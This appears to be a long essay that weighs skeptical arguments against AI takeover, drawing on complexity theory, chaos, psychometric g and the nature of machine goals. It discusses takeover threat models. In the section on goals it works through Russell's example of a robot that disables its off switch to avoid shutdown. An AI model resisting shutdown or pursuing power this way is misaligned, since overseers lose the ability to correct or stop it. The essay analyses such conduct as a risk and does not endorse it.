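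Gwern's older essay answers similar arguments from the technologists Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold. In his reconstruction, important problems are so hard that a much smarter machine could solve only slightly larger ones than people can, which would give it little advantage. He disputes nearly every step. As the SAT and touring examples show, useful cases are often easier than the worst case, and a good approximation is often enough. Complexity theorists also deliberately ignore how fast a computer is and how many copies of a program are running, both of which would matter a great deal in a contest with people.

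A slight advantage can also be decisive. Chess is hard in much the way Adams describes, because the number of possible games multiplies with every move. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating of 3358, against a peak of 2882 for Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player. *Complexity no Bar to AI* calculates that the program would be expected to win about 94 percent of games between them, and about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Neither the program nor Carlsen can play perfect chess. In a passage Gwern quotes, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson says that robots would not need fast solutions to NP problems to defeat humanity, only better rules of thumb than evolution gave us.

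Adams is still right that if the steps needed double with each added item, a million times more computing power lets a machine handle only about 20 more items, however clever it is. For this reason, a machine that always found the perfect plan is almost certainly impossible. But the catastrophe argument doesn't require a perfect plan, and the machine's opponents would face the same difficulty with less computing power.

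His proposal for barriers has a practical weakness, because even an unbreakable code doesn't protect a message from someone who gets around the code. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has done this, including planting bugs in computers being shipped to customers, tapping cables between data centers, and stealing keys. The mathematical difficulty of breaking a code is often among the least important factors in a system's security.

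### Conjectures that fell and a limit that became a theorem

Another weakness, which events in 2026 exposed, is that much of the wall Adams describes consists of conjectures. He wrote in April that serious people mostly don't worry about AI making cryptography obsolete. HAWK was then a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found in 60 hours for about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the strength of a key, so one that was supposed to take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take 2⁶⁴, more than 10¹⁹ times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

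Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack didn't break cryptography in general. But it did show that cryptographers trust codes like this one mainly because many capable people have tried to break them and failed. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not make these codes safe, because it would guarantee only that *some* cases of a problem are hard, and a code needs nearly every key to be hard to break.

In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two older conjectures about how quickly certain problems can be solved. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The obvious methods take about *n*² steps, and since the 1990s many computer scientists had assumed that no method could improve on the exponent 2. They made a similar assumption about finding the shortest routes between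 all pairs of points in a network, with an exponent of 3. The paper's algorithms lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened.

The improvement has almost no practical value. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 reduces the work by about 1 percent, and the overhead of a more complicated method would probably cancel that out. The result matters because researchers had used these two assumptions to argue that many other problems could not have faster solutions either, and those arguments no longer work. It also shows that refuting a conjecture about a problem's difficulty doesn't necessarily make the problem much easier to solve.

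The following month, AI systems proved a limit on computation. To find the *permanent* of a square table of numbers, you choose one number from each row, with no two in the same column, and multiply them together, then add up the products for all possible choices. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, it is *ad* + *bc*. The more familiar determinant is the same except that half the products are subtracted, which gives *ad* − *bc*. A computer can find the determinant of a 100-by-100 table in about a million steps, but nobody has found a comparably fast method for the permanent.

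On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). VP ≠ VNP means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a matrix grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size. It is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions for the Lean proof checker.

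No machine, however intelligent, will find a short recipe for the permanent that uses only additions and multiplications. A claim that a superintelligence could do so would contradict established science. But the theorem covers only exact answers and only recipes of that kind. If none of the numbers is negative, a randomized method that Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda published in 2004 can quickly approximate the permanent as closely as anyone likes.

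VP ≠ VNP is now a theorem, so it applies to every possible solver. The evidence for a conjecture about hardness is mostly that everyone who has looked for a fast method has failed, and until recently everyone who looked was human. That evidence becomes weaker when a new kind of solver arrives, but how much weaker depends on the conjecture. HAWK had received two years of scrutiny, while P ≠ NP has received more than fifty, and a fast method for any one of thousands of NP-hard problems would have refuted it. We can reasonably remain very confident in P ≠ NP and be much less confident in the security of a new cryptographic scheme.

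### The argument from complex systems

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue, without relying on computational hardness, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general intelligence of a human being, is impossible. They say that a computer can only run a mathematical model, and that no adequate model of a brain or a society can exist because these systems are *non-ergodic*.

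A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. The standard counterexample, from the physicist Ole Peters, is a gamble in which a player repeatedly tosses a coin and multiplies their money by 1.5 for heads or 0.6 for tails. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so a large group of players gains 5 percent a round on average. But a single player who gets heads and tails equally often multiplies their money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5 percent a round. If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,000 because a few players are extremely lucky, while the typical player has 52 cents.

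Training makes a model's errors small on past data, but this ensures small errors on future data only if both come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings keep changing in ways no past sample covers, so good results in training and testing never guarantee good results in use.

They are right that the model has no such guarantee, but neither do people, and the lack of one doesn't mean that the model will fail. Some non-ergodic processes can also be modeled. One sentence is enough to describe the gamble completely, and its long-run behavior is easy to predict if we track the logarithm of the player's money instead of the money itself. Landgrebe and Smith say that this simple example does not carry over to real complex systems. They may be right, but then non-ergodicity alone doesn't make those systems impossible to model, and they need a further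 argument.

A common reply to them is that a brain is a physical system, and a computer can in principle simulate any physical system. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a principle of this kind in 1985, with a quantum computer doing the simulating. Landgrebe and Smith have three answers:

- The principle is a conjecture about physics, and nobody has proved it.
- A simulation would need the equations and the exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could ever measure.
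- A perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one possible course of events. It would not predict an open-ended environment.

The first answer is correct, and the second is a good reason to think that nobody will copy a brain particle by particle. The third sets too high a standard. A real brain doesn't predict an open-ended environment reliably either, and a simulation that coped as well as a person would already be an AGI. They also concede that a complex system's dynamics may be computable once known. Their claim of impossibility therefore depends on nobody being able to obtain the models, which no theorem shows. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping* (Ozkirli, 2025) makes a more cautious claim of the same type, that complexity barriers may limit how well neuroscientists can link brain activity to behavior.

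All of this would matter more if building an intelligent machine required a model of the brain. Van Rooij and colleagues, who are critics of AGI, give an example that suggests it doesn't. There are many methods for sorting a list, and brains, computers, water pipes or groups of people can carry them out, so someone who wants a sorted list doesn't need to know how a human sorter's neurons work. Landgrebe and Smith point out that drugs and brain diseases impair thinking. This shows that human thinking depends on the whole brain, but they conclude more broadly that intelligent behavior requires the whole system to function. An intelligent machine might also need most of its parts without those parts resembling the brain's, just as an airliner needs most of its parts but not those of a bird.

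Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that people respond well to non-ergodic situations without preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. So at least one kind of physical system copes with an environment that nobody can model completely. Landgrebe and Smith have not shown why only living systems could do so.

### Are the test results real?

Their second criticism concerns the evidence that AI systems have general abilities. Much of this evidence comes from benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, some of which turned out to be flawed. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was for a time a standard measure for new models, and the best scored nearly 80 percent. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve and finding serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Several companies'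 models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On a newer test that used private code, leading models at first scored only about 23 percent.

These faults can make a model look better or worse than it is. Remembered solutions raise its score, but some of the faulty tests rejected working programs, which lowers it. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer test was also deliberately harder, and that a flawed test doesn't prove a model lacks the ability it was meant to measure.

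Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on material outside their training data. Open research problems test this well because no training data can contain an answer that nobody has found. The proof of VP ≠ VNP and the attack on HAWK both count against the prediction. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that explicit rules can capture mathematics but not a conversation or a war. But machines could still outdo people at mathematics, code-breaking and probably much of engineering, and these fields cover a good deal of the work that matters for power.

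The atmosphere is a fairer test of Landgrebe and Smith's view, since they count all of inanimate nature among the complex systems that mathematics cannot capture. AI systems now forecast parts of the atmosphere's behavior better than any earlier method. Landgrebe and Smith allow for partial and approximate models, but these can be very useful.

### Chaos and the value of better forecasts

Chaos limits how far ahead the weather can be forecast. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially. Suppose an error in a forecaster's data doubles every two days. Measuring twice as accurately then lets the forecaster predict two days further ahead, and predicting 20 days further takes measurements about a thousand times as accurate. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day weather at around two weeks.

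Pinball reaches such a limit quickly. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for the research group AI Impacts in 2023, calculated that each bounce off a pin multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about five. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom grows to a couple of centimeters, about the size of the pins. No computer can predict the game beyond that point, because nobody can measure the ball's starting position more precisely than the size of an atom.

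The AI Impacts essay *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) applies this to AI. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of everything in nature and could calculate the entire future. Some descriptions of superintelligence come close to this. The essay argues that chaos makes such prediction impossible even with unlimited computing power, because the machine would still lack the necessary information about the present. A claim that a machine could foresee everything therefore conflicts with well-confirmed science.

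Hurricane forecasts show that better thinking can still improve predictions substantially within that limit. A model that Google DeepMind published in August 2026 makes three-day forecasts that are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In the first part of the 2026 season, its five-day forecasts of storm paths were up to 30 percent better than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones, as meteorologist Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026).

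Models like this start from much the same satellite and weather-station data as the older ones, so most of the gain comes from using the data better. Even after decades of work by experts with supercomputers, the older forecasts were evidently less accurate than chaos allows. The gain is one extra day of warning, which is enough to evacuate a city, but nobody expects AI to predict where a hurricane will be in three months.

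It is less clear how far this applies to human affairs. A commenter on the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* objects that any plan depends on how people react to it, and that the uncertainty grows with each step. Nobody has shown that societies are chaotic in the strict sense, with errors that grow at a known rate, but long chains of predictions about people do go wrong. A takeover plan that depended on foreseeing fifty human decisions in a row would probably fail, whoever made it.

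But few successful plans require predicting everything in advance. A driver on an icy road doesn't need to calculate every skid beforehand, which would be impossible, because they can watch the road and correct the steering as they go. Gwern quotes a remark that the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed to John von Neumann, that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Von Neumann was too optimistic about the weather, which nobody has managed to control. But someone who can steer a process only needs to predict as far ahead as their next correction, and a machine that observes and reacts faster than people do can make its corrections sooner.

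## Testing against psychology: whether intelligence is one scale

Kevin Kelly's main objection to superhuman AI is that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. On his site, The Technium, he compares the idea of a ladder of intelligence, rising from small animals to geniuses, to the old belief in a ladder of evolution. He challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla. He thinks nobody can, because each animal combines many kinds of thinking at different strengths. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it left several thousand acorns. Kelly expects the same of machines, and adds that a mind built to do everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist.

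François Chollet objects that intelligence depends on its setting. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes a summary in which he says there is no such thing as general intelligence, because a brain is only one piece of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a later post in which Chollet calls intelligence a "conversion ratio" with an upper limit. He compares improving it to rounding a ball, which can't get much rounder once it is nearly round.

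If Kelly is right, the claim that machines can become more intelligent than people is meaningless rather than false. Psychologists have spent more than a century studying whether mental abilities form a single scale, so there is evidence to check Kelly's view against.

### What *g* measures

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If two tests have equally spread-out scores and a correlation of 0.5, people who score 10 points above average on one typically score about 5 points above average on the other. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different mental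 tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that could account for such correlations. Suppose a large group of people take three tests, with these results:

- Vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.56.
- Vocabulary and puzzles correlate at 0.48.
- Arithmetic and puzzles correlate at 0.42.

If a single factor explains all three correlations, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their *loadings*, where a test's loading is its correlation with the factor. Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third gives the square of the vocabulary loading: 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles. The square of a loading is the share of a test's *variance*, or spread in scores, that the factor accounts for. The shares here are 64, 49 and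 36 percent, an average of about 50 percent.

Psychologists call this common factor *g*, for general intelligence. It usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance in test batteries. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reports that *g* predicts school results, job performance and health better than specific abilities do on their own. Kelly is wrong if he means that no general measure works for people. But *g* usually leaves at least half of the variance unexplained, so a person can easily be good with words and bad at puzzles.

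A more important limitation is that *g* describes differences between people. If everyone's scores doubled, every correlation would stay the same, and so would the share of variance that *g* explains. A population of identical people would have no *g*, because their scores would not differ, though each person could still reason. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that Spearman's factor is a feature of the group tested and does not measure how general any one mind is.

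*g* also doesn't have to be a single thing inside a head. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes *psychometric g*, the statistical pattern, from *psychological g*, a single capacity that would cause the pattern. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the pattern could arise without any such capacity. Suppose a mind contains 100 small, unrelated processes, and each test uses a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 processes, and if all the processes matter equally, their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Factor analysis would find a strong *g*, although no part of this mind is general.

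Two newer theories develop this idea. In *process overlap theory*, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, the shared processes are mainly those that control attention and working memory. Nearly every test uses them, so a weakness there limits performance on all of them. *Mutualism*, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains the pattern by how children develop. Abilities start out unrelated, but improving one helps improve the others, as when a child who reads well learns more from a mathematics textbook.

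Researchers still disagree about which explanation is correct. If Thomson or his successors are right, an engineer could not make a machine smarter by increasing a single quantity called intelligence, but could still improve its memory, reading and arithmetic separately.

### From mice to people

Burkart and colleagues reviewed the evidence for general intelligence in other animals. They use *g* for a factor that describes differences within a species and *G* for one that describes differences between species.

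The best evidence for *g* in animals comes from mice. Researchers test them on tasks such as learning a maze or telling smells apart, and one factor usually explains 30 to 40 percent of the variance. Studies of chimpanzees, dogs and several birds have found something similar. One analysis of *G* combined results from 24 groups of primates on nine kinds of laboratory problem, and a single factor correctly predicted 85 percent of the species rankings. Another used published reports of behavior such as tool use, innovation and deception in 62 primate species. One factor explained 65 percent of the variance and correlated with brain size.

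Studies that pooled individuals from several species did not find a general factor. One tested 23 great apes, and another analyzed how 99 apes and monkeys from seven species performed on 17 tasks. Burkart and colleagues suggest that individual scores are noisy and that the species may have been too similar to show differences in *G*. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for *G* still depends on how researchers group the data.

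Critics accept many of the correlations but doubt what they mean. In a commentary published with the review, Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch point out that a harmful mutation often damages several abilities at once. Test scores could therefore correlate even in a species that has only specialized skills. Another commentary, by Ruben Arslan and colleagues, notes that people's test scores also correlate with health and height, which fits this explanation. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (2017), Shuker, Barrett and colleagues call general intelligence a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait. Arslan's group also complained that the review listed no species in which a well-designed search for *g* had failed. Song sparrows may be such a species. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports that researchers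 found two factors in them instead of one, though unreliable scores might explain that.

None of this research gives a scale that runs from mouse to human. A mouse that scores highest on maze and smell tests can't be placed on a scale based on vocabulary and arithmetic, because the two sets of tests have nothing in common. The primate studies do rank different species on the same measures, so Kelly goes too far when he says there is no evidence of such an order. But those studies cover only nonhuman primates and the behaviors that researchers chose to count, so they can't be used to rank an octopus or anything more intelligent than people. Arden and Zietsch warn against ranking species at all, on the grounds that "a smart elephant makes a lousy bat". The chart Kelly criticizes in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, like any that puts an animal, a genius and a superintelligence on one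 line, is therefore an illustration that isn't based on measurements.

### Factor analysis of AI systems

Researchers have applied the same method to AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Ilić and Gignac did this for 591 language models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed 156 models and found a general factor across ten benchmarks. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results on all five of his main benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a public leaderboard from July 2026 with 421 entries, some of them the same model at different settings, and had complete results for 96 entries. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes an earlier analysis of 29 models by Ryan Burnell and colleagues.

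| Study | Systems with full results | Tests | Variance on the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of all variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of all variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% of all variance; 75% of shared variance |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because shared variance excludes variance specific to a single test. Still, in every study in the table except Burnell's, the first factor is stronger than *g* is in people.

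Much of that strength may arise because newer models tend to be better at everything. Similarly, reading scores and foot size would correlate strongly among children aged five to fifteen, because older children read better and have bigger feet. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first factor's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the factor's share of shared variance fell from about 75 to 60 percent, though the sample was too small to be sure the fall was real. A strong factor remained in both cases.

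Ilić and Gignac give other reasons for the high figures. Benchmarks often have hundreds or thousands of questions, and models don't get tired, so their scores contain less random error than people's. When they counted only the shorter tests, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63, still above the human figure. Their tests also used only text and included nothing on spatial ability. They call their factor "artificial general ability", partly because high scores might reflect learned knowledge more than intelligence.

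Krakauer argues that the general factor has begun to break up as companies build models that specialize in reasoning. In his data, its share of the variance peaked at 92 percent and then fell to 64 percent, but the last figure comes from four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. He also reports that after he removed the general factor, the remaining correlations between benchmarks were mostly negative and averaged −0.24. This is weak evidence of specialization, because when five tests load about equally on a factor, removing it leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero for each model, which forces the average correlation to about −0.25 whatever the models are like. His finding that advanced mathematics grouped with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, is more informative.

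Zhu also tested how much a single score misses. A model's average result on the other benchmarks explained 77 percent of the variance in its scores on tests that imitate paid work. Replacing the average with three factors raised this to 81 percent, at least with the statistical methods that fit best. A single score therefore captures most, but not all, of the differences between today's models.

These correlations are compatible with Kelly's claim that a general-purpose mind must give something up. Families with bigger houses tend to have bigger cars because some families have more money than others, even though nobody can spend the same dollar on both. In the same way, a model with more computing power and better data can beat a smaller one at everything, even if its designers had to give up some mathematical ability for better conversation.

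### An uneven profile

Models can show a strong general factor even if each one is brilliant at one thing and poor at another. Suppose three models score 80, 90 and 100 in mathematics and 20, 30 and 40 in controlling a robot. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all the variance. If people score 60 in mathematics and 95 with the robot, every model is far better than people at mathematics and far worse at controlling the robot.

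Real models are uneven in this way. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, the same month that AI systems proved some of the best-known open conjectures in mathematics. That month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis tested the model's factual knowledge at its highest effort setting. When it failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59 percent of the time instead of admitting ignorance. The firm also had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, but succeeded in only 61 of 100 attempts.

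Haznitrama and colleagues looked for weaknesses of this kind in slightly older models, using tests that psychologists normally give to people. In one, the player opens boxes to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that hasn't held it before. A good player avoids boxes that can no longer contain the token. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it received the boxes only as an image, and 0.99 when it also received a text description that added no new information. Human players did about equally well in both formats, and their main difficulty was remembering earlier moves. The models were given the full list of moves but often failed to use it. Only eleven people took part, so the human averages are rough, but the gap between images and text appeared in all three of the study's tests.

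This supports Kelly's description of AI as a different kind of mind with its own mixture of strengths. It also means that human abilities are a poor guide to a machine's. Human abilities tend to go together, so someone who could prove a famous conjecture could almost certainly keep track of a few boxes in a picture, but it isn't safe to assume the same of a language model.

### What the argument needs

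The catastrophe argument does not need a single scale of intelligence. It needs machines that beat people at the abilities that matter for gaining and keeping power, and each of these can have its own measure. In the following invented example, the best human teams score 100 on each ability:

| | Engineering | Planning | Breaking into computers | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human teams | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
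| Machine A | 180 | 110 | 150 | 105 |
| Machine B | 120 | 160 | 110 | 130 |

A is the better engineer and B is the better planner, so there is no fact about which is more intelligent. The answer depends on how much weight someone gives to each skill. But both machines beat the human teams in every column, so they would also beat them on any weighted average with positive weights. "More capable than people at what matters for power" is therefore a meaningful claim, and it could be true even if "more intelligent" has no general definition.

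Kelly predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares AI to industrial machines, which together outdo human bodies at running, lifting and cutting, although no single machine beats an average person at everything. He may well be right, but this limit would give people little protection. A tank can't climb a tree or thread a needle, but it can still kill an unarmed person. His comparison also allows that specialized machines could together outdo people at everything relevant. They would be dangerous as a group only if they worked toward the same end, or if people lost control of them separately.

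Kelly's point about trade-offs has a similar weakness. A trade-off limits what a designer can get from fixed resources, but a data center can use far more power than a brain. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues more broadly that skeptics such as Kelly mistake the constraints on evolved brains for constraints on intelligence in general.

If intelligence belongs to a whole system, as Chollet claims, machines can still be compared with people, but the comparison is harder for a machine to win. A person working with libraries, laboratories and colleagues can do far more than a person alone, so a fair test would compare machines with human institutions. But machines can use the same libraries and laboratories, and work with people or with copies of themselves. As for the perfectly round ball, there probably is a limit to how much anyone can learn from a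 given amount of experience. No learner can predict a fair coin, for example. But nobody has shown that people are close to that limit in general, and a limit on learning per example does not limit total skill. If two learners are equally efficient, the one with a thousand times more practice will usually be better.

Kelly's point does rule out some common ways of talking about superhuman AI, such as describing a machine as having an IQ of 10,000. On modern tests, an IQ score expresses a person's position among other people, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. On that scale, the highest scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. A score of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above average, which doesn't correspond to any ability anyone could describe or test.

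It also rules out inferring one superhuman ability from another. A machine that outperforms every mathematician might still be mediocre at persuading voters or repairing a power station, and a rising score on a general index would not show otherwise. This matters because a takeover might fail at its weakest step. A system that is superhuman at engineering and persuasion but hopeless at controlling physical equipment will fail at a plan that needs all three, unless people or other machines help it. GPT-6.2 Astra's 39 failures with the simulated robot are good evidence that it could not run a factory without people, whatever it can do in mathematics. They are much weaker evidence about its successors, because no finding in psychology implies that this ability must keep lagging.

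## Whether machines can have goals

A machine that beats the best human teams at engineering could still be a mere tool, dangerous mainly because of the people who use it. The argument that AI systems might take over needs three further claims:

1. Machines can behave purposively, choosing actions because of where they lead.
2. They will do so across long and varied tasks, even when people get in the way.
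3. Their purposes will favor gaining power.

These claims should be judged separately. Something can fit either description without trying to take over the world. A thermostat fits the first, and a diligent employee fits the second.

### How a machine can act for a purpose

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published an explanation of purpose that applied equally to animals and machines. They based it on *negative feedback*, in which a system measures the gap between its present state and a target and acts to reduce it. One of their examples was a torpedo that seeks a ship. If the ship turns, the torpedo's sensors register the change and its rudder corrects the course. The present error is enough to steer the torpedo, so the explanation doesn't require future events to cause present ones.

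According to *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017), goal-directed systems reach the goal from many starting points and can usually get around obstacles. Simple feedback handles obstacles poorly. For example, a torpedo that steers straight at a ship may hit a sandbank. A program that searches over plans does better because it uses a model of the world to predict where each sequence of actions would lead, then picks one that ends at the goal. If a route planner's map is updated to show that a bridge is closed, the planner discards every route over the bridge and picks the best of the rest, even though nobody wrote a rule about that bridge.

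In *reinforcement learning*, a machine learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. Suppose a robot earns 6 for cleaning the kitchen and 4 for cleaning the hall. It starts with an estimate of 5 for each, and after every job it moves that job's estimate halfway toward the reward it received. After one try at each, its estimates are 5.5 for the kitchen and 4.5 for the hall, so it chooses the kitchen. The owner then cuts the kitchen reward to 3. The robot cleans the kitchen once more, and its estimate for the kitchen drops to 4.25. That is below the hall's 4.5, so it chooses the hall next time.

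The reward changed the robot's choice, but a reward does not determine exactly what a machine learns to pursue. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a program that its designers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to pursue the keys, and in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

Purposive behavior has been observed in machines, and several mechanisms that produce it are well understood. Critics who say machines can't have goals are usually denying something other than this behavior.

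### "Machines cannot want"

John Searle, who devised the Chinese room thought experiment, argued that human desires have *intrinsic intentionality*, meaning they are about something regardless of how an observer interprets them. In his view, a thermostat "wants" the room to be warm only in the sense that water flowing downhill "tries" to reach the bottom, because in both cases an observer attributes the purpose.

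The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that a system has desires if treating it as a rational agent with desires is a good way to predict what it does. Someone playing against a chess program will do better by assuming that it wants to protect its queen than by studying its circuits. He also argued that human purposes are no more intrinsic than a machine's, because natural selection gave them to us.

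The catastrophe argument doesn't depend on whether machines really want anything. If Searle is right, a torpedo only behaves as if it wants to hit a ship, but it can still sink the ship. Like the debate about consciousness, this one would matter to the danger only if real wanting produced some behavior that imitation wanting could not.

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun make a more relevant objection. They accept that machines can have goals, but deny that intelligence brings a drive to dominate. People seek status because evolution favored ancestors who did, and engineers don't need to build that urge into a machine. This argument is correct but incomplete. It is close to what Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that a system's intelligence does not determine its final goals. That thesis also implies that intelligence alone would not make a machine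 kind.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answers that a machine could resist people without any drive to dominate. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) repeats his line that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Suppose a robot scores 1 for delivering coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it can disable the switch without penalty, so a robot that maximizes its expected score will disable the switch.

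In an online debate with Russell in 2019, LeCun replied that sensible designers would build safeguards into the objective. Suppose they subtract 0.2 for touching the switch. Disabling it then gives 0.8, less than the 0.9 for leaving it alone, so the robot leaves it alone. But if the chance of being switched off rises to 30 percent, leaving the switch alone gives 0.7, and the robot disables it again. The safeguard works as long as the penalty is larger than what the robot would gain by disabling the switch. Whether designers can ensure that for a capable machine in unfamiliar situations is an engineering question, and neither side's answer conflicts with established science.

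### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantified Dennett's idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They measure how much better we can predict a system's behavior by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

The paper's example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. A prediction's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did, averaged over many moves. Random guessing gives each direction a probability of 0.5 and scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best prediction based on cheese-seeking scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference between the two scores, 0.19. It would be 0.69 if the mouse always went toward the cheese and 0 if it wandered at random. It would also be 0.69 if the mouse always fled the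 cheese, because its moves would be just as predictable.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and the same moves fit all three. With two competing mice, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. They are right that the score measures how well a description fits a system, but a description can still be good enough to predict what the system will do next. A more serious difficulty is that two descriptions can fit equally well in testing but predict different behavior later, as happened with the keys and the chests.

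MacDermott's measure also confuses motivation with skill, since a clumsy mouse that wants the cheese gets a low score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two with this ratio:

(actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

In one study, eight language models stacked simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimeters high. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors of about 10 percent, so the model needed to measure each block several times. The researchers tested measuring skill separately by asking each model to estimate the height of one block. Suppose random pairs average 15 centimeters, the model's measuring skill would get it to 17, and it reaches 16.5. It has gained 1.5 of the 2 centimeters its skill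 allowed, so its goal-directedness is 0.75.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, but no model clearly did so on the tower task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

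The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the ratio measures a real property of the models. But all the tasks involved blocks, and the models date from early 2025 or before. Everitt and colleagues also point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short. A model that stops measuring early may be trying to keep its answer short rather than making a weak effort to build the tower.

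### Do models have preferences of their own?

The goals in those tests came from the researchers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for goals that nobody had assigned. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made 23 language models choose between them two at a time. They then looked for a utility function, a score for each outcome, that would account for the choices.

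Larger models had more consistent preferences. If a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, its preferences form a cycle and no set of scores can fit them. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle. Some of the preferences were ugly; GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models.

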